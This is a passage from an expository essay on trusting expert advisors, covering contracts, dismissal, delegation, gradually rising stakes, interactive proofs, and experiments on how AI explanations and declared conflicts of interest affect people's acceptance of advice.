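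Another way to save money is to do a cheap check first. Saig and colleagues calculated the best contract from existing data on how three older OpenAI models answered 805 questions. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was to have a person compare it with another model's answer. The best contract required this comparison only for short answers. It paid the provider $0.47 if a short answer won and $0.03 for any long answer. Length was useful because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the best one.

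They assumed that an answer good enough to win the comparison was worth $2 to the customer. Under the contract, the customer then gained an average of $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract without selective checks. In a second case, the customer could run a few tests on computer code and then decide whether to run more. As testing became more expensive, the best policy changed from running more tests after a perfect result to running more after a complete failure, and then to running no more tests.

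These are calculations from data, and no provider worked under the contracts. Checking is also easier in this case than it is for the factory manager. A person comparing two answers can often see which is better, and the customer can average out mistakes over many similar jobs. The manager may have only one new plant to build and may need an expert just to understand the audit.

### Punishing bad advisors or finding better ones

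Dismissal can deter poor performance, and it can also replace a poor advisor with a better one. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes punishing poor performance from selecting good types. A voter can punish a politician for what they did in office, or choose whichever of the politician and the replacement is likely to be better. A board considering whether to dismiss its chief executive faces the same choice, as does a manager whose engineer has just recommended a bad pump.

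The two aims can conflict. Suppose nine in ten new engineers are honest and one in ten is an exploiter who cheats 20% of the time. With the success rates used earlier, 90% for honest engineers and 72% for such exploiters, ten good results raise the odds that an engineer is honest from 9 to 1 to about 84 to 1. One failure lowers them to 30 to 1, and a second to about 11 to 1, which is still better than the 9 to 1 for a new engineer. A manager who only wants the best engineer from now on will therefore forgive two failures, and an engineer who knows this can cheat twice without much fear of dismissal.

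*Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* (Woon, 2012) describes the same problem for voters. If they care only about selection, their threat to punish bad performance is not credible. In Woon's laboratory experiment, however, people strongly tended to vote on past performance, contrary to the theory's prediction. A threat of punishment may therefore be more credible than the theory implies, because people carry it out even when they would do better to forgive.

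Incentives can also make it harder to tell who is good. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that this happens when effort can substitute for ability. For example, an able engineer may find a fault in an hour, while a poor one needs all day. If the threat of dismissal makes both work all day, both find the fault and the manager learns nothing about their ability. If both work only an hour, only the able one finds it. Effort and ability can also reinforce each other, for instance when only an able engineer can make good use of extra time. Stronger incentives then make ability easier to see, so the manager gets both more effort and better information. Honesty can be hidden in a similar way. If a threat makes exploiters behave well, the manager cannot tell which engineers to keep on when the threat stops working.

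Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study the long-run effects of monitoring and dismissal. In their model, some politicians always work hard, and others are opportunists who like being in office but dislike effort. Voters see results that depend partly on luck. At each election, voters choose between the incumbent and a new politician from the same pool, picking whichever one they expect to work harder now.

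If effort is burdensome, results are a poor guide to effort, or politicians are impatient, the threat of dismissal can't make opportunists work hard all the time. Surprisingly, this guarantees that voters eventually find a good politician whom they keep for ever. Opportunists keep shirking until their results are bad enough for voters to remove them, while each good politician has some chance of building a reputation strong enough to survive bad luck.

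If conditions are better for discipline, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work hard, but there are others in which some opportunists shirk indefinitely. In these others, voters sometimes remove an incumbent who is more likely than a newcomer to be good, because they expect an opportunist with a good reputation to shirk more than a new one would. This expectation can be correct, since politicians who expect to lose office despite good results have less reason to work.

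These results should reassure the factory manager only somewhat. The manager may go through many bad engineers before finding a good one, and no decision in the model matters far more than the others. Opportunists in the model shirk often enough to build up a record of poor results, but an engineer who waits for the contract to build a new plant before exploiting the manager would have no such record.

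### Dismissal for bad luck

Honest advisors also give advice that turns out badly. If 10% of an honest engineer's proposals fail and the manager dismisses engineers after any failure, only about 12% of honest engineers will still have their jobs after 20 proposals.

This is unfair to engineers and also weakens the threat. Let m be the chance that an honest advisor loses the job in any period, and f the chance that one who cheats does. The condition for honesty becomes

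B − 1 ≤ δ(f − m) / (1 − δ(1 − m))

If m is 0, this is the original condition. If δ is 0.9, honest advice fails 10% of the time and dishonest advice always fails, the threat of dismissal deters cheating only when B is at most 5.3, compared with 10 if the manager never dismissed anyone unfairly. If dishonest advice fails only half the time, the limit is 2.9 instead of 5.5. The limits are lower because an honest engineer who may soon lose the job anyway has less of a future to protect, and because cheating adds less to the risk of dismissal.

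A more forgiving rule protects honest engineers but lets cheats get away with more. The manager can avoid some of this trade-off by judging what the engineer did as well as how it turned out. Suppose a pump fails after an engineer compared six suppliers and recorded the reasons for choosing one. The failure is much weaker evidence of cheating than if the engineer had asked only one supplier, a cousin. But the manager can see this difference only by monitoring the engineer's work, and has to pay for that monitoring even when the pumps work.

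### Too competent to keep

In Schottmüller's model, an advisor may lose the job because the principal is sure of their competence. Each period, the advisor recommends one of several options. One option suits the principal, and one, chosen at random, pays the advisor a bonus. The principal follows the recommendation and learns whether it was suitable, but never which option carried the bonus. A competent advisor has good but imperfect information about which option is suitable, while an incompetent one can only guess and always recommends the bonus option.

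An advisor whose competence is in doubt has to be careful, because another bad result might convince the principal that the advisor is incompetent. But an advisor everyone thinks is brilliant can blame several bad results on bad luck, and is therefore free to chase bonuses. The principal can foresee this, and so has no reason to keep paying attention.

In Schottmüller's numerical example, there are three options, and a competent advisor's first choice is suitable 90% of the time. The discount factor is 0.95. The principal's alternative to the advisor is only slightly better than guessing. The equilibrium depends on how likely the principal thinks it is that the advisor is competent:

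| Probability that the advisor is competent | What a competent advisor does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | Always recommends the bonus option | Ends the relationship |
| 35% to 75% | Always recommends the most suitable option | Keeps the advisor |
| Above 75% | Often recommends the bonus option even if it is probably unsuitable | May dismiss the advisor after a bad recommendation |

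When the principal is almost certain that the advisor is competent, the advice is suitable only about 34% of the time, barely more than the one in three expected from guessing. The principal dismisses the advisor often enough after bad results to prevent even worse advice. A competent advisor lasts fewer than seven periods on average, whatever the principal believed at the start.

Both sides would do better if the advisor could credibly promise to always recommend the most suitable option. The bonus option would still be the most suitable one a third of the time, and over a long relationship these bonuses would be worth more to the advisor than any payoff in the equilibrium. But the principal can't check what the advisor knew, so the promise isn't credible.

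Schottmüller gives the real example of Jack Grubman, a prominent stock analyst whom the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission fined $15 million and banned from the industry for life in 2003. According to Schottmüller, Grubman recommended AT&T shares as part of a plan to get his children into a sought-after preschool, which he explained in a private email that later became public. When another company hired Grubman as a consultant a year later, its share price rose, which suggests that investors still thought he was capable.

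The model does not justify hiring advisors of doubtful ability. Every advisor in it wants the bonus, so greater certainty about their competence gives the principal no evidence of good motives. In Sobel's model, some advisors are friends, and a principal who becomes surer of having a friend has no reason to dismiss that advisor. Very patient advisors can also last much longer, because they value future bonuses almost as much as the current one.

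Some loss of effort may even be part of a sensible arrangement. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos find that voters best motivate politicians by making their jobs more secure after good performance. Politicians then work hardest in their first term, because doing well promises them an easier time later, and their effort tends to fall the longer they stay in office.

The most direct remedy is to remove the bonus. Schottmüller suggests this as a reason for independent, non-profit consumer organisations. In 2003, U.S. regulators made ten large investment banks separate research from investment banking and stop linking analysts' pay to investment banking business. This reduced the conflict of interest but did not end it, because analysts still received commissions on trades.

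### When there is nobody else to ask

All these threats assume that the principal can manage without the advisor. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) consider a government minister who relies on a permanent official, as in the British television comedy *Yes Minister*. The minister can't dismiss the official and has no other source of information, so the only available threat is to stop listening.

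Suppose the official reports on one project after another, and only one in three deserves approval. The minister wants to approve only those, but the official wants them all approved. If the minister ignored the official, the best policy would be to reject everything, which is right two thirds of the time. If the official always told the truth and the minister always believed it, the minister would be right every time. In principle, the minister could achieve this by threatening never to listen again after a single lie.

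But if the minister carries out the threat after the official lies, the minister will be right only two thirds of the time and the official will never get another project approved. Both would be better off if they agreed to forget the lie and start again. An official who expects this agreement has no reason to fear the threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for arrangements that the minister and the official would never both want to abandon, which game theorists call renegotiation-proof.

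They proved that no such arrangement lets the minister get close to being right every time. In this example, the minister can be right at most five sixths of the time. At that limit, the official tells the truth, and the minister approves all the good projects and a quarter of the bad ones. With four good projects and eight bad ones, the minister wrongly approves two and decides the other ten correctly.

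After a lie, the minister punishes the official by following only half the reports and rejecting the other projects regardless of what the official reports. An official who returns to telling the truth then gets two projects in twelve approved instead of six. The minister still makes ten correct decisions, because the only mistakes are two good projects among those rejected automatically. The minister loses nothing by punishing the official, and so has no reason to stop. A minister who was normally right every time would be worse off punishing a lie, and would always want to forgive it.

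The minister has to approve some bad projects to get honest reports. Kivinen and Kuzmics suggest that a customer who depends on one seller may similarly have to pay a little too much, or sometimes buy something that isn't quite right. Their model is otherwise favourable to the minister, because the truth comes out after every decision and both sides care a great deal about the future.

The factory manager can legally dismiss the engineer, but may be in much the same position as the minister if nobody else understands the production line. The engineer can make this worse by keeping poor records and discouraging the firm from training a deputy. If a replacement would need a year to learn the line and the firm would lose £500,000 in the meantime, the manager will probably overlook a £50,000 fraud. A trained deputy would make dismissal a real threat again but cost the firm a second salary.

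## How much authority and how large a stake should the advisor get?

A manager who cannot replace the engineer can still choose which decisions to hand over and how much money depends on each. Even when their interests differ, letting the engineer decide can be better for the manager than asking for advice, because an engineer who expects the manager to make a different choice given the same facts has a reason to distort them.

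In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a biased advisor passes on. Suppose the factory needs a new machine, and the best capacity is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 1,000 parts an hour. Only the engineer knows the best figure. The engineer always wants a somewhat larger machine, and the manager knows how much larger. Let θ be the best capacity, a the capacity the firm buys, and b the extra capacity the engineer wants, all in thousands of parts an hour. The manager loses (a − θ)² and the engineer loses (a − θ − b)².

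If b is 0.1, the engineer wants 100 parts an hour too many. The engineer would add 100 to each figure if the manager took it literally, and 200 if the manager subtracted 100, so the manager can't believe an exact figure, though a rough one can be believable. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the advisor divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth. Here the engineer says "small" when the best capacity is below 300 and "large" when it is above. The manager buys the middle of the interval, which is 150 or 650.

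The engineer has no reason to lie about this. When the best capacity is 300, the engineer wants 400, which is halfway between 150 and 650. The engineer therefore prefers the smaller machine when the best capacity is below 300 and the larger one when it is above 300. The interval for "small" is shorter, so a recommendation against the engineer's bias is more precise.

An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the manager's average loss, so the total loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without the engineer, the manager would buy a 500-part machine and lose an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. The advisor can use N intervals only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.02 allows five intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the advice is worthless.

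### Letting the advisor choose

If the manager lets the engineer buy the machine, it will always be 100 parts too large, and the manager will lose 0.1² = 0.010, a third of the loss from listening. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In this example the limit is a bias of about 0.29, so the manager does better by delegating than by listening at every bias for which the advice is worth hearing.

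With a bias of 0.3, the manager loses 0.090 by delegating and would do slightly better by ignoring the engineer. But the manager can also let the engineer choose any capacity up to 700, which reduces the loss to 0.054. When the best capacity is below 400, the engineer still buys 300 parts more capacity than is best. Above 400, the engineer always buys a 700-part machine, and 700 is the average of the best capacities in that range. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b, and the manager then loses b² − 4b³/3.

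| Engineer's bias | Loss from listening | Loss from full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Bengt Holmström wrote an early paper on delegation in 1980. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found that a principal does best to permit a single unbroken range of decisions when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

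A cap works only if the manager keeps the promise not to interfere below it. When an engineer with a bias of 0.3 orders a 500-part machine, the manager can work out that 200 would be best and will want to change the order. An engineer who expects this will stop placing orders that reveal the best size so precisely, and the manager will again get only rough advice. Alonso and Matouschek's earlier paper, *Relational delegation* (2007), examines principals who can commit only partly. A principal who deals with one advisor after another may keep the promise because breaking it would lead later advisors to reveal less.

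Dessein's result has exceptions. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official makes the reports less precise, which gives the junior less reason to distort them. For some degrees of conflict, the minister does better by listening to these less precise reports than by delegating.

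### When the bias is unknown or hostile

These calculations assume that the manager knows the engineer's bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but full delegation loses 0.13 instead of 0.090 because squaring gives large errors more weight. The manager should lower the cap from 700 to about 640, which gives a loss of 0.057.

Uncertainty about the direction of the bias matters less. Suppose the manager knows only that the engineer wants a machine either 300 too large or 300 too small. If the manager allows any size between 300 and 700, the loss is 0.054 in either case, the same as when the manager knows the direction. The extra limit adds no loss because an engineer who wants large machines never wants one below the lower limit, and the same reasoning applies to the upper limit for an engineer who wants small machines.

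An enemy of the kind in Sobel's later model is far more dangerous than a biased engineer because it wants whatever is worst for the manager. An enemy free to choose any capacity from 0 to 1,000 would pick whichever extreme was further from the best capacity. The average loss would be 0.583, seven times the loss from buying a 500-part machine without advice. If the manager is 80% sure that the engineer is a friend with no bias, full delegation gives an average loss of 0.117, which is worse than having no engineer. The best range to allow is then about 330 to 670, which reduces the average loss to 0.059. If the manager is 95% sure, the best range widens to roughly 170 to 830, and at 50% or less the manager should allow no choice.

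So a principal can sensibly give some discretion to an advisor who falls well short of Total Trust, the condition for letting an expert make every decision. But the range has to exclude the worst outcomes, and the manager must be able to identify them. This is fairly easy when choosing the size of a machine, but much harder when choosing between two designs for a plant, because the manager may not know which features could ruin the firm.

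### Authority on paper and in fact

The factory manager has never formally delegated anything, since every proposal still needs a signature. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who always approves keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. In the terms of the machine example, the manager has in effect delegated fully and without a cap.

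In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out at most one project. All the projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that nobody would choose a project blindly. If the boss's own investigation succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate's succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it benefits her on average and choosing blindly could be much worse. Approving a project she doesn't understand is therefore rational in the model. But the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite is good for the boss on average, and an exploiter's favourite may not be.

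It might seem that the manager should simply investigate more. Aghion and Tirole point out that this can discourage the subordinate, who gains nothing from finding a project if the boss is going to overrule him. Suppose the manager's favourite project is worth 100 to the firm and the engineer's is worth 80. If the manager investigates successfully with probability E, the engineer makes less effort and finds a project with probability 1 − E. The firm then expects

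100E + 80(1 − E)²

In this example, half-hearted supervision is the worst policy. A manager who never investigates gets 80, while one who succeeds half the time gets only 70, even before counting the cost of investigating. A manager who succeeds 90% of the time gets 91, because that manager hardly needs the engineer any more.

Checking makes an agent behave better in an audit but discourages initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model, because the principal is looking for different things. An auditor looks for conduct that both sides already know is wrong, such as taking a bribe. The boss in the model looks for a project she would prefer to the subordinate's, so he may lose the decision without having done anything wrong. A manager who wants to deter fraud without discouraging initiative should therefore check who owns the supplier and let the engineer choose between honest suppliers.

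Full delegation encourages even more effort, because nobody can overrule the subordinate, but the effort may go to the wrong things. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision learns which action suits their own interests. An expert who must persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount such information, and so may also investigate what matters to the listener. When this leads the expert to gather information equally useful to both, asking for advice works better than delegating, the reverse of Dessein's usual result.

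Formal authority also affects how much the engineer explains. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate may have information that would make it easier for the boss to investigate. If their preferences differ a lot and he is likely to find the option he prefers, he withholds this information, because an informed boss would overrule him. He would not have this reason to withhold it if he had the right to decide. An engineer may therefore explain poorly to protect their real authority, even without planning to exploit anyone.

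Even an uninformed principal can benefit from a veto. Aghion and Tirole describe a case with three serious projects, one of which would harm the principal. If the subordinate can prove facts about the projects, the principal can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one, even if she doesn't know which of the other two is better. But where nothing can be proved, Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

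Another arrangement lets the subordinate start a project without permission, while the boss can stop it later at some loss to herself. She will then intervene only when a lot is at stake, so he keeps most of his motivation. This works for buying a batch of pumps that the firm can return, but not for building a new plant, because the boss would learn that the site was a mistake only when it was too late to reverse the decision.

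Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, and keep those they already know well from experience. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment decisions at headquarters and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. The factory manager might follow the same rule by letting the engineer buy pumps freely but handling the decision about the plant separately. An engineer who wanted to exploit the manager's trust would then have to wait until the plant decision came up.

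### How fast should the stakes grow?

The obvious precaution is to start an advisor on small decisions and move to larger ones if all goes well. In Joel Watson's models, this makes cooperation possible however unlikely the other party is to be trustworthy. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who are unsure of each other and choose their stakes together. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a principal who sets the stakes alone and an agent who cooperates or betrays. If the stakes rise quickly, a bad agent will wait to betray the principal until they are high.

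A short calculation gives the speed at which this happens. Say that cheating once brings an exploiter B times the current stake and ends the relationship, while a period of honest service costs the exploiter 1 times the stake in unwelcome effort. The stake is now s and will be gs next period. Cheating now is worth Bs. Serving honestly now and cheating next period is worth −s + δBgs, where δ is the discount factor. The exploiter waits if

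g > (B + 1) / (δB)

With B = 5 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 6/4.5, or about 1.33. If the stakes grow by less than a third each period, the exploiter cheats at the first opportunity, when little is at stake. If the stakes grow faster, the exploiter waits until the growth stops and then cheats on the largest decision so far.

Some exploiters value honest service at +1 times the stake instead of −1, and they wait whenever g is above (B − 1)/(δB). Hua and Watson analyse this case. The table shows how quickly the stakes must grow for each kind of exploiter to wait, again with δ = 0.9.

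| Gain from cheating (B) | Exploiter who dislikes honest service | Exploiter who enjoys it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% per period | Waits even if the stakes don't grow |
| 12 | 20% | 2% |
| 30 | 15% | 7% |
| 100 | 12% | 10% |

In the top row, the exploiter who enjoys the job would never cheat at steady stakes, by the dismissal condition, because the job is worth ten periods' benefits and cheating is worth five. The manager might employ such a person happily for decades. But the exploiter would cheat on a single decision more than 2.25 times as large as usual if ordinary ones were to follow.

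Large gains have opposite effects in the two columns. A bigger B makes an exploiter who dislikes the work more willing to continue for another period, but makes one who likes it more eager to exploit the manager now. A manager who doesn't know which kind to expect can't choose a growth rate that exposes them all. Rates low enough to tempt most exploiters also make the stakes grow slowly. At 10% per period, the stakes take 49 periods to grow a hundredfold, compared with 18 at 30%.

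### What starting small costs

Suppose the principal gains the stake each period from an honest advisor and loses 20 times the stake when an exploiter cheats. Exploiters have B = 5 and dislike the work. If the principal starts at the full stake of 1, exploiters cheat at once, and an honest advisor is worth 10 in the long run. Trusting the advisor is then worthwhile only if the advisor is more than two thirds likely to be honest. If the principal starts at 0.01 and raises the stake by 30% per period until it reaches 1, exploiters still cheat at once, but the principal loses only a hundredth as much. Trusting the advisor is then worthwhile even if the advisor is only 8% likely to be honest.

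The drawback is that an honest advisor spends 18 periods on smaller jobs and is worth only 2.4 instead of 10. If the principal is more than about 72% sure at the start that the advisor is honest, beginning with the full stake is better than following this schedule. Similarly, a hospital that made every experienced surgeon begin with minor operations would expose some frauds, but it would also waste the skills of its good surgeons.

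*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) found the same trade-off in the laboratory. In the basic game, a sender who trusts nobody keeps 24 points each round. High trust gives the sender 56 points if the receiver is trustworthy and 0 if not, while low trust gives 32 or 20. Some senders could choose low, medium or high trust, and others only high trust or none. The researchers compared the two versions under four sets of conditions. The low and medium options raised the two players' joint payoffs under only one set, in which some receivers were computers that always defaulted and trust brought the sender relatively little. Under those conditions, many senders without these options refused to trust at all. Under the other three, most senders were willing to take the risk, and the low and medium options either made no difference or reduced joint payoffs.

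Other experiments broadly support caution, at least for the person doing the trusting. In *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, an online experiment with four schedules of stakes, principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal throughout. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) reported mixed results from a game in which people could invest in each other in small, increasing amounts.

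### Sticking to the schedule

The weakness of the 30% schedule is that the principal will want to abandon it after the first period. Every exploiter is supposed to cheat in that period, so a principal whose advisor doesn't cheat then can be certain the advisor is honest. The principal will want to go straight to the full stake, since there seems to be no point in another 17 periods of small jobs. Exploiters can foresee this, and they will all be honest for one period if that will multiply the stake by a hundred.

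Hua and Watson illustrate the problem with an agent who has about a 38% chance of being good. Bad agents gain between 11.5 and 30 times the stake by cheating. In one equilibrium, all the bad agents cheat in the first period. In another, with the same mixture of agents, none of them cheats until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. The principal would be tempted to abandon either plan. In the first, she would want to skip ahead once the bad agents had gone. In the second, she would want to stall at period 30 by repeating period 29, in which everyone cooperates.

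Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the principal would never want to change in these ways. Under such a plan, the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum. Agents with the most to gain cheat earliest and others follow at higher stakes, so each success makes the principal a little surer of the agent. Once the last bad agent has cheated, the principal keeps the stakes at their maximum. A principal who can't commit to a schedule thus has to accept some betrayals at higher stakes.

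The principal may prefer a late betrayal. Hua and Watson found that if she loses less from a betrayal than even the least tempted bad agent gains, she prefers an equilibrium in which bad agents wait until the stakes are near their maximum, because she benefits from their good service in the meantime. If she loses more than the most tempted agent gains, she wants them all to cheat at the start. Bad advice about a plant can cost a firm millions and bring the engineer a far smaller bribe, so the factory manager should want to find out early whether the engineer is dishonest.

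*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which the person receiving advice may have hidden interests, and the advisor stops telling the truth after seeing them act on those interests. If the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement leaves most of the stakes until later, so that even someone with hidden interests has a reason to behave well for now. A larger conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth in the stakes. In one two-period case, 80% of the total stake comes in the second period. This schedule is meant only to postpone the point at which hidden interests show, which keeps the relationship useful for as long as possible. The recipient's good behaviour in the meantime is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave at the end.

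### A few small tests before a large contract

Many organisations give a newcomer several small jobs and then one very large one. Suppose the exploiter with B = 5 who dislikes honest service knows that the large contract is coming. This exploiter will serve honestly through five small jobs in order to exploit the contract if it is more than about three times as large as each job. With twenty small jobs, the contract has to be about 23 times as large. For a plant worth 100 ordinary proposals, the exploiter would serve honestly through 33 of them, and the manager would learn nothing about the exploiter's motives from any of them.

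The small jobs would work as a test if the exploiter didn't know about the plant. An exploiter who expected only more jobs of the same size would cheat on the first proposal. But the plant is hard to keep secret, since engineers can usually see what their predecessors went on to do, and the firm will probably ask the engineer whether it needs a plant.

Dividing the contract is more reliable. If the firm could build the plant in thirteen stages, with the first about as large as an ordinary proposal and each later stage 30% larger than the last, the same exploiter would cheat immediately instead of waiting. An exploiter who enjoyed the job would still wait for the last stage, which is only about a quarter of the plant. This assumes that the manager can tell how each stage turned out before approving the next, but bad foundations may not show until the building is on top of them.

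## Do explanations, disclosed interests and second opinions protect you?

A manager who can't tell whether a building's foundations are sound can ask the engineer to explain the design and to declare any interest in the firm that will build it. The manager can also ask another engineer for a second opinion.

The value of an explanation depends on how hard it would have been to explain a false claim equally well. If a skilled liar can always produce a convincing explanation, you learn little from hearing one.

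### Checking without understanding

For some claims, a liar cannot produce the evidence. Suppose an advisor says that 8,633 is not a prime number, because it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors takes some searching, but you can multiply them in a minute without knowing how the advisor found them. If 8,633 were prime, no two smaller whole numbers would multiply to give it. You therefore don't need to know whether the advisor is honest, what they stand to gain or how often they have been right before.

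Computer scientists have extended this idea to claims that have no such simple check. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier chooses some of the questions at random, so a dishonest prover can't prepare for them.

A factory manager could use a simple version. Suppose the engineer says that one of two bearings is worn and sounds different, but the manager hears no difference. The manager can toss a coin out of the engineer's sight to choose a bearing, run it and ask the engineer which one it was. If the bearings sound the same, the engineer can only guess, and the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the manager can be almost certain that the bearings sound different, even without hearing the difference.

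Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can settle a very wide range of questions, including which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. However, the prover may need an impossible amount of computing power to find the answers.

The twenty answers show only that the bearings sound different, not that the noisy one will fail soon or that the firm should buy a new one from the engineer's cousin. Most advice combines a few claims the manager could test this way with judgements about cost and risk that are much harder to turn into a precise question.

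### Stories that fit the facts

Many explanations are stories that make sense of facts the listener already knows. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested how well such stories work when the advisor has a reason to mislead. Investors saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and knew that it had changed its chief executive once. They had to estimate its chance of success under the current chief executive. An advisor told them when the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it. Some advisors earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low.

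Suppose the company succeeded once in the first three years, every year in the next three and twice in the last four. In fact, the chief executive changed after year six, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An advisor who wants a high estimate can say that the change came after year three and raised the chance from 33% to 72%. The company's record is about 1.6 times as probable under this false story as under the true one. Because the advisor writes the story after seeing the results, he can fit it to accidents in them, so it can match the record better than the truth does.

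Investors judged stories largely by how well they fitted the record, so advisors chose explanations that fitted it. Given a choice between an advisor's story and the true process, investors chose the advisor's story 49% of the time. Stories also misled investors who knew that the advisor had seen the same facts as they had.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether or not it was right. Several experiments from 2026 tested this with language models.

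In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model had answered half of the questions wrongly, and participants had to judge each answer. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also compared AI advice with and without explanations, the second using logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools.

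| Experiment | People who accepted correct advice, without and with explanations | People who rejected wrong advice, without and with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 46% → 42% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 46% → 53% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, LSAT questions | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

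In the first two rows, explanations helped people accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. Such explanations are still useful if the advisor is usually right and the errors are random. If 90% of the advice were correct, the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would raise the share of right decisions from about 67% to 71%. But an exploiter chooses when to give bad advice, and will choose a decision with a lot at stake.

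The LSAT result is much more encouraging. A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge the answer, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text. Patients usually have nothing to check the explanation of a diagnosis against.

Showing people arguments for and against the answer may also help, but the evidence is weak. Each group in Palod and colleagues' experiment had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the seven-point improvement in rejecting wrong answers could easily be due to chance. An exploiter who had to supply both sides could also give weak arguments against the recommendation. Palod and colleagues also found that people who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning accepted more correct answers (75%) and no more wrong ones (54%) than people who saw only the answer. This result is more favourable to showing the reasoning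 than their conclusion, which is that it persuades people without informing them.

More persuasive wording doesn't seem to make people's decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no style of explanation improved their accuracy. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The explanations in this study supported the AI's real predictions, but Marusich and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberately deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

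Links to sources may protect people better, because they give readers something to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers from a language model. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in such studies look at the sources, much as nobody in Dixon checked Rita Crundwell's explanations.

### Advisors who declare an interest

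A principal can learn from a declaration of interest which recommendations to doubt, but not how much to doubt them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, even a principal who knows the advisor's exact bias can't simply subtract it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all students, played advisors or clients. Clients estimated the value of six jars of coins and earned more for closer estimates. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

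Some advisors earned more if the client's estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. Half of the second group worked under a rule requiring that clients be told about this in large bold type directly under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undeclared conflict | Declared conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
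| Advisor's recommendation | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with an undeclared conflict recommended figures about $3 above their private estimates, and those with a declared conflict went about $7 above. Clients who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, although the advice had risen by $4.

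Cain and colleagues give two reasons why declaring an interest might make advice worse. Advisors who expect clients to discount what they hear may exaggerate to compensate, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. These warnings had no detectable effect.

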